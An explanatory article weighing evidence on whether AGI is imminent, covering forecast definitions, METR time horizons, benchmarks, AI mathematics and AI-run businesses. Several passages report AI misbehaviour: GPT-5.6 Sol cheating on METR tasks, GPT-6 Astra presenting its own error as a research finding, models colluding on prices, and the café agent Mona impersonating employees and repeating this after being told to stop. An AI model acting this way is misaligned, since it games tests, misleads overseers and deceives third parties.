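# Is artificial general intelligence imminent? The evidence, and how to weigh data that is not public

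## What is being claimed when someone says AGI is near?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all intellectual work at least as well as people do. The term dates from the 1990s, when a small group of researchers wanted a name for machines that think broadly, unlike programs that can only play chess. Several companies now say they intend to build AGI, and some of their leaders and some independent forecasters expect it within a year or two. A few think it is already here. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), published that month by the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, noted that neither man offered a definition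 or a test. The field has no generally accepted test for AGI.

### One name, several thresholds

*AGI*, a short overview by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, lists several definitions of the term. Mark Gubrud, writing about international security in 1997, used it to mean systems that rival the human brain and can replace it in nearly any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions set an economic threshold, either $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10% a year. METR's own definition is AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that take months.

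One model can pass some of these and fail others. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found researchers on both sides who hardly disagree about what the models do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI came with the first large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because people could ask them to do almost anything, even if they did it badly. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, says today's models don't qualify because a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. Agüera y Arcas is judging models by their breadth, and Bach by how well they learn and reason.

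Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People often call this "AGI", though the distance between the two may be very large. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places AGI at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligence in the report, a system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. A system that matched human experts in every field, without exceeding them, would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

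An intelligence explosion is a process, where AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability. AI speeds up AI research, the research yields better AI, and the better AI speeds up research further. Whether this runs away depends on how long each doubling of ability takes. If every doubling takes the same time, growth is exponential: fast, but steady. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is then

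$$12 + 8.4 + 5.88 + \dots = \frac{12}{1 - 0.7} = 40 \text{ months.}$$

On paper, ability becomes infinite in month 40. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, though Genewein and colleagues note that people also use the word loosely for any very rapid takeoff. Nothing physical grows without limit, so real growth would eventually level off into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows at what point. If each doubling takes longer than the last, AI still improves but there is no explosion. The kind of explosion that forecasters discuss most is driven by software. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, written in 2025 to accompany a fictional scenario of the coming years, describes it as vast improvement within months or years, mainly from using computing power more efficiently rather than from having more of it.

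These milestones need not arrive together or in a fixed order. AI research is only one kind of intellectual work, so an intelligence explosion could begin with systems that are excellent at research but useless at much else. AGI could also arrive and be followed by years of ordinary progress. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a mathematical model from the AI Futures Project, a group that specialises in these forecasts. In some of its simulated runs, superintelligence follows within months of the full automation of AI research. In others, the explosion stalls and superintelligence arrives only after more computing power becomes available.

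An AI capability can exist before its effects appear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between the first system with a given ability, its wide use in products and workplaces, and measurable change in the economy or national security. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show its full productivity gains. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months), so that lag may be a poor guide to AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Definitions alone can move a date by decades. The same survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But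 definitions don't explain all the disagreement, as Sarma and colleagues also report that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Thresholds precise enough to forecast

The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the word "AGI" and instead forecasts narrower milestones, two of which come up often in the current debate.

The lower threshold is the Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the group's November 2026 forecast, that a company has reached SAR when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Because the comparison is with humans working without AI, a company could pass the threshold while its own human researchers were still adding something.

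The group uses a stricter definition in its model. A SAR dropped into a present-day AI company must show as much "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) as a full staff of human researchers, each as good as the best one, using 1% of the company's computing power. It must also be able to take over all the coding, using another 5%. Even a definition this exact can change. In the group's earlier work, a SAR also had to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous than the best researchers, so a SAR date from early 2025 refers to a harder target than one from late 2026.

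The higher milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model defines this in terms of jobs. With the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the system must be able to fully automate 95% of the jobs in the United States that people can do remotely. Because there may not be enough chips to automate all of these jobs at once, the system only has to be able to automate any tenth of them at a time, using half of the country's AI computing power. The test excludes jobs that can't be done remotely, such as plumbing and nursing. It also concerns what the system could do, not actual employment, so a system could meet it while every remote worker still had a job.

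Nobody will run these tests as written, but they are useful because two people who give different dates for TED-AI know they disagree about the world, not just about what the term means. People arguing over "AGI" often can't tell which kind of disagreement they have.

### A timeline is a spread of dates

A forecaster's timeline is a probability distribution, a set of chances spread over the years in which something might happen. Newspapers, and often forecasters themselves, reduce it to a single year, and they can do so in more than one way. For example, an invented forecaster might hold the following beliefs.

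| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| Later | 47%, spread thinly over many years | |

The forecaster's most likely single year for AGI (the mode) is 2027. The median, the point by which the chance reaches one half, falls in 2030. "AGI in 2027" and "AGI in 2030" are both fair reports of this forecast, but a reader who saw them in two newspapers would think that the forecaster had changed position or that two experts disagreed. Even the most likely year is not very likely, since the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that 2027 will pass without AGI.

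This confusion arose with the scenario *AI 2027*, which was named for a most likely year, although its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 at publication. Another contributor, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, gave the group's timeline as three to five years from April 2025, or 2028 to 2030. When the group published a new model some months later, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median and reported the difference as a delay. The group objected in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Its forecasts had moved later, but by less than the newspapers reported.

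A second number makes a forecast much easier to interpret. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to come in 2026 or 2027. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* contrasts this with the view of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. From those two statements alone, the gap could be explained by Amodei giving a mode and Erdil a median, and by their using different thresholds. But a month later Amodei added "almost certainly no later than 2030", which leaves little chance of a much later date and shows that the two do disagree. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends routinely reporting two points, such as the years by which the chance reaches 20% and 80%.

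Many forecasts also carry a condition. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is different from expecting one in 2027 whether or not there is a slowdown. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 60% chance by a certain date if nobody slows down on purpose, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. If a company or government then announced a pause, the 45% would fall but the 60% would not change. Conditional forecasts are more useful to anyone deciding whether to slow down, because they show what the decision might change. They are also easier to defend if the date passes without the milestone, since the forecaster can say that the condition failed.

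### Keeping score, and changing one's mind

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days to which a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Checking this takes a long record of forecasts. Good forecasting also requires more than calibration. In a town where it rains on a fifth of all days, someone who says "20%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. AGI forecasts are hard to check even for calibration, because the event is new and few forecasts about it have come due.

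Between the forecast and the event, evidence arrives, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a belief ought to move. It is simplest in terms of odds. A 20% chance of rain means odds of 1 to 4, one part for and four parts against. The rule is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio},$$

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

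Suppose the odds of rain this morning are 1 to 4, and a neighbour walks past with an umbrella. She carries it on 80% of the days that turn out wet and on 10% of the days that stay dry. The likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8, so the new odds are 8 to 4, a probability of about 67%. If she carried the umbrella every day, the ratio would be 1, and seeing it should not change the odds.

A second neighbour with an umbrella and the same habits would multiply the odds by 8 again, to 16 to 1, but only if the two had judged the sky separately. If both heard the same radio bulletin, the second umbrella adds little evidence. Many AI forecasts likewise draw on the same few measurements, so each additional forecast may add little.

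### What stands behind a date

Some of the evidence cited for an AGI date is published. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar interactive games, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Outsiders can disagree about what these scores mean while working from the same data. ARC Prize itself warns that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

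Reasoning from a model combines data like these with assumptions to estimate the year AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its model's settings are based on evidence and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It put the model online so that anyone who disagrees with a guess can change it and see how the date changes. Critics can dispute each step of such a forecast.

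When a speaker cites data without showing it, readers can't tell what it is or how much it should count. In December 2025, Kokotajlo included "some private info" among the reasons for his timeline and said it pushed him towards somewhat earlier dates, though he did not change his median. He openly said the information existed, which many people don't do, but readers could judge it only by how reliable he had been before.

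Most forecasts mix these kinds of support, and this can be hard to see from outside. When Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier in November 2026, their largest reason was a METR report on the pace of progress inside Anthropic, which published METR's conclusions but little of the data behind them. They put METR's estimate into their model to get a date. Anyone can rerun the model with other settings, but outsiders have to take METR's estimate on trust.

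## What do tests of AI capability show?

METR became known for measuring AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Anyone can recompute these horizons, unlike METR's estimate for Anthropic. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July podcast episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Wiblin calls METR's chart of time horizons "maybe the most-watched graph in AI".

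### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI tests give a score out of 100, from which a reader can learn little about what work a model could do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used human working time as the unit instead. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer could score automatically. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

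METR then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used its own estimates.

Next, each model tried each task about eight times. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results:

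$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes people, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. Both $\beta$ and $h$ are chosen to best match a model's record. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter. A model with a five-hour horizon would therefore succeed in about 80% of attempts at one-hour tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, in about 20% of attempts at 25-hour tasks.

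The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached 110 minutes. The best fit over that period was a doubling of the horizon every 207 days, or about seven months.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on each one can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the group posts new results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the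 rest, so letting it try again would help only with the mixed third.

### From seven months to four

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time stayed at 196 days when measured from 2019, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

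Some of that speed came from the change of tasks. With the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new suite raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the measured growth between them faster. Both suites show faster growth in recent years, but the rate depends on which tasks METR includes.

METR then began to run out of tasks that were hard enough. At the start of 2026, the longest horizon on its chart was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast from that January, whose median for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because the model failed at so few of the long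 tasks. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, now guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December, though it might no longer be possible to measure.

When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

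A different problem arose in June, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The lowest and highest figures are more than four doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at the fast rate. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

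METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, though models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Evidence from outside the main suite is consistent with this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes agents (models that act on their own with software tools) rebuilding complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take a person weeks. Agents can easily check their own progress on such projects.

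### How far away is a month of work?

Kwa and colleagues chose a working month, 167 hours, as the horizon to forecast. New employees often start to earn their keep after about a month, so an AI that could handle a month-long task might also be able to pick up the background knowledge that a job requires. Starting from 16 hours, the most that METR's 228 tasks could reliably measure, the distance is

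$$\log_2 \frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4 \text{ doublings}.$$

That takes about 14 months if the doubling time is four months, and about 24 months if it is seven. Counting from May 2026, when METR reached its 16-hour limit, the faster rate gives a date in the summer of 2027 and the slower rate gives one in the spring of 2028. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029.

This calculation assumes that the trend continues. Growth in computing power may slow down and slow the trend with it. Kwa and colleagues think that automating AI research would more likely speed the trend up.

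The 16-hour figure is also in doubt. If the true horizons are all shorter by the same factor, the trend line moves down but keeps its slope, so the projected date moves later by a fixed number of doubling times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

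The choice of which people to time matters more. METR's testers start each task knowing nothing about the project, as a new contractor would. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on a small set of repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. The table shows how much each correction would delay a one-month horizon.

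| Correction | Factor | Extra doublings | Delay at the four-month rate | Delay at the seven-month rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human times are too long | 2.3 | 1.2 | 5 months | 8 months |
| The model must succeed 80% of the time | about 5 | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
| The comparison is with people who know the code | 5 to 18 | 2.3 to 4.2 | 9 to 17 months | 16 to 29 months |

Suppose the milestone is a month of an experienced employee's software work, done successfully four times out of five. With the delays from the last two corrections added together, the fast trend reaches it during 2029 and the slow trend in 2031 or early 2032. Those dates are still soon, but much later than next summer. They assume each correction is constant, but knowing the code may well help more on a month-long project than on a short repair, which would make the dates later. On the other hand, the times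 used for human workers could be too short, which would make every date earlier.

Equal steps on the chart may also represent unequal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the recent acceleration may be an artefact. This can't explain all of the acceleration, because horizons have kept growing quickly well above that stretch. On the revised suite, they rose from about two hours for o3 in April 2025 to about twelve for Opus 4.6 in February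 2026. That is 2.6 doublings in ten months, or one roughly every four months, although the Opus 4.6 figure is rough.

Cotra doubts that the unit will stay meaningful for much longer. A team can divide a month-long project into parts, but it can't usefully split the debugging of one small fault. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, yet many large software projects may be closer to a collection of short problems than they look. If so, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of almost any size by dividing them up, and the last doublings would hardly matter. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task.

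### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons come from a single set of tasks, nearly all of them about software. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines about 40 benchmarks from many fields. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. METR's curve is based on a related method, but METR gets a task's difficulty from the time people take, while the ECI infers difficulty from models' scores.

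The index makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose one model scores 95% on an old benchmark and 30% on a new one, and a later model takes only the new one and scores 60%. The first model's results show how much harder the new benchmark is, so the fit can place the later model on the same scale as much older models that took only the old benchmark. Individual benchmarks stop being informative once models approach full marks, but the index can remain informative as long as harder benchmarks are added.

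The index rose fairly steadily from 2022 to 2024. Wiblin reports that it has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering, though other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI put the pace since then at about 14 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra, and a week later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. At 14 points a year, the five-point gain from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2 would have taken about four months, but it took about two. A gap between two models is weak evidence for a new trend, but according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's study of Anthropic also found that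 the company's progress on the index had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025.

It is hard to say what five points would mean in practice, because the index has no outside unit. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off of combining so many tests. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but it can't show how much more work the better model could do. The index also has the same gaps as its benchmarks. If few of them test long or poorly defined projects, a model's score can rise without the model improving at those.

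### Learning an unfamiliar game

A model might do well on coding tests because it has practised on millions of similar problems. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, is meant to rule that out. Players have to figure out for themselves how each game works. When the ARC Prize foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1%.

Later scores depend heavily on the setup, meaning the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The standard setup is the same for every company's models, while the adapted one preserves the reasoning of OpenAI's models between requests. The November figures come from Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models that month, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

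| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | under 1% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks the September results down by how much reasoning the model was allowed to do. On the standard setup, the score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted setup, it never fell below 96%, even with reasoning switched off. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the model losing its reasoning between moves on the standard setup. Human players keep theirs, which is an argument for treating the adapted score as the fairer comparison with people. The standard score is better for comparing companies, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it.

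Either way, models' scores rose from almost zero to well over 50% in six months on a test designed to resist practice. Models and people still differ in cost. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra's run cost $26,098 on the standard setup and $17,332 on the adapted one, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. The games are also small, closed worlds, and skill at working out their rules may not carry over to a workplace.

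### Mathematical discovery

In all these tests, somebody already knows the answer or at least knows that people can find one, whereas open problems in mathematics have no answer to copy. In July, Wiblin's main example of AI progress in mathematics was an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. AI has since helped solve far more famous problems. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Some 10,000 agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result the next day.

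These cases were part of a wave of AI results. The LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months during that wave. Counterexamples, which a fast computer might find by brute search, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

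This makes it hard to argue that AI can only repeat what people have already worked out. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the models alone. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis before, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

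Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and people had stated these problems precisely long ago. Choosing a problem worth solving is a different skill. For METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

### The record of predicted obstacles

People who expect AGI soon answer lists of limitations like these by arguing that sceptics have named obstacles before and AI has kept getting past them. Wiblin gives the example of autumn 2025, when the programmer Andrej Karpathy was calling AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Others argued that agents could not do significant jobs until they became 100 times more reliable, or could keep learning after their training ended. Two months later, Karpathy had reversed his opinion, and tens of thousands of programmers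 were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5.

As far as Wiblin can tell, nobody had removed any of the supposed obstacles. Companies had trained bigger models on more data, and each step of a long task had become less likely to go wrong. Because these gains compound across steps, a modest improvement can look like a sudden breakthrough to someone who sees only whether the whole project works. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 50 steps in a row on 36% of attempts. At 99.5% per step, it will do so on 78%.

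This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will fail a particular test because it lacks some ingredient. It is weaker evidence about abilities that no test covers. Companies put more effort into coding than into any other skill, partly because code can be checked automatically, which lets a model practise on huge numbers of problems and learn from each success. An obstacle that didn't matter for a self-contained programming project could still matter in a job where the goals are vague and nobody learns for months whether a decision was right.

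## Does AI do equally well at messy work, and does the economy show it?

Most jobs are at least partly "messy", the term forecasters use for work where the goals are unclear, feedback is slow and no program can check the result. A chief executive, for example, has to decide which problems deserve attention, deal with odd ones as they turn up, and choose among options that nobody has listed. Wiblin thinks the strongest case against AGI arriving soon is based on this kind of work.

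Models can practise coding easily because their attempts can be checked automatically (researchers call this training method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards). A model can make thousands of checked attempts at a coding problem, while a café manager who orders too much bread gets one attempt per day and may never find out whether the order or the weather was to blame. If messy work gives a model so much less to learn from, models should be worse at it today and improve at it more slowly. There is good evidence that they are worse, but the evidence on whether they improve more slowly, which matters more for a forecast, is poor.

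### From set tasks to a month of files

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, is the tidiest test of professional work. Professionals with long experience in 44 occupations, from estate agents to financial advisers, wrote tasks that can be done on a computer, and graders compare a model's answer with a human expert's. At launch, the best models won about 40% of the comparisons. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's, an Anthropic model, less than 5% of the time. The first graders were people and the later ones were AI models, which may favour AI work. But less than a year earlier, AI graders still preferred the human answers, so Wiblin is confident that the models have improved a lot. The test leaves out most of the messiness of real work, because somebody has already decided what needs doing and written it down.

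Vending-Bench 2 simulates a whole job. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in business roles, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may try to cheat the model, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in August. That figure isn't comparable with the $10,000 because it comes from a version in which models ran competing machines and began to coordinate their prices by email.

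Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, a figure it calculated (roughly $206 a day for 302 days) rather than observed by having people play. The winning strategy, which is rather strange, is to bargain suppliers' prices down to almost nothing and then sell only high-margin goods such as family-sized bags of Doritos. Models miss it because they don't step back and work out how to maximise profit. Some newer models have scored lower than older ones because their makers trained them to avoid cut-throat tactics, so the score does not measure ability alone.

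ORGWorld, a newer simulation, tests models on nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they must follow an organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models scored below 20%.

AA-Briefcase, launched in mid-2026, asks for a month of work in fields such as product management. The model has to sort through thousands of disorganised files and balance the demands of people who want different things. Claude Fable 5 led, but it completed everything in a task only about 3% of the time. Such a low number partly reflects the all-or-nothing scoring. If a task had 20 separate requirements and a model met each of them 84% of the time, independently, it would meet all 20 in

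$$0.84^{20} \approx 3\%$$

of attempts. At 95% per requirement, the figure would be 36%. A 3% score is therefore compatible with a model that does most of the work properly, and it could rise very quickly.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects, each with the client's brief and files. Human judges decide whether the client would get work at least as good as the professional's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best score was 2.5%, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. Claude Fable 5 has since reached about 16%, roughly double the next best model's score, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

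### Trying to automate an office

Epoch AI, the research group behind the Capabilities Index, has tested models on its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October). Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

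The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean the work is 65% automated, because the unmet requirements may be the hard ones. They also note that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much the models it was testing could write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A capable junior researcher might make the first mistake, but the second is more worrying because it would have misled a manager who trusted the report.

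In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard. Even the two in the title, which rank highest on Epoch's index of dozens of benchmarks, still can't do a small research group's work unsupervised.

AI has made some progress on messy work, though. When Epoch's Anson Ho tried earlier to automate his own job, AI failed every task. By October 2026, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now give AI part of that work.

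### Let loose in the world

The AI Village is a project that gives groups of models real-world goals to pursue on their own. The models have raised $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, recruited 39 participants for an experiment and sold $200 worth of merchandise. Wiblin finds this record unimpressive. Earlier models lost track of what they were doing until a person stepped in. Current ones can keep going, but they spend far too much time planning.

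Andon Labs has gone furthest, with a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm that AI manages almost entirely. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive, and other agents under it handle purchasing, logistics and customers. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. People still do the physical work, and in the San Francisco shop Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

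The café's agent, Mona, got through Swedish bureaucracy and arranged electricity and broadband. It also made up a floor plan for an outdoor seating application, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. When the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

In its first two months the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000, which implies spending of about $26,000. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in. Revenue averaged about $170 a day in the first two months, so it has probably fallen since.

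The shop began with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Its agent, Luna, predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Three months in, the balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent. Luna is reasonably good at running the shop day to day but does almost no long-term strategic planning.

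These are two small businesses in expensive cities, and many cafés run by people fail too. Nobody opened a human-run café on the same street with the same money, so the losses don't measure how much worse the AI is than a person. The AI's specific mistakes are better evidence, because few human managers would order eggs they couldn't cook, and fewer would impersonate a colleague again after being caught.

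### Is the gap closing?

Models have plainly improved at messy work, going "from catastrophic failure to mere failure", in Wiblin's words. But we can't tell whether their performance on messy work is catching up with their performance on clean tasks, because there is no common unit for comparing the two rates of improvement. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index illustrate the problem, since both compare AI with professionals and both have scores from autumn 2025 and mid-2026.

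| | Autumn 2025 | Mid-2026 | Gain in percentage points | Later score as a multiple of the earlier | Growth in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (cleaner) | about 40% | about 95% | 55 | 2.4 | 28 times |
| Remote Labor Index (messier) | 2.5% | about 16% | 13.5 | 6.4 | 7 times |

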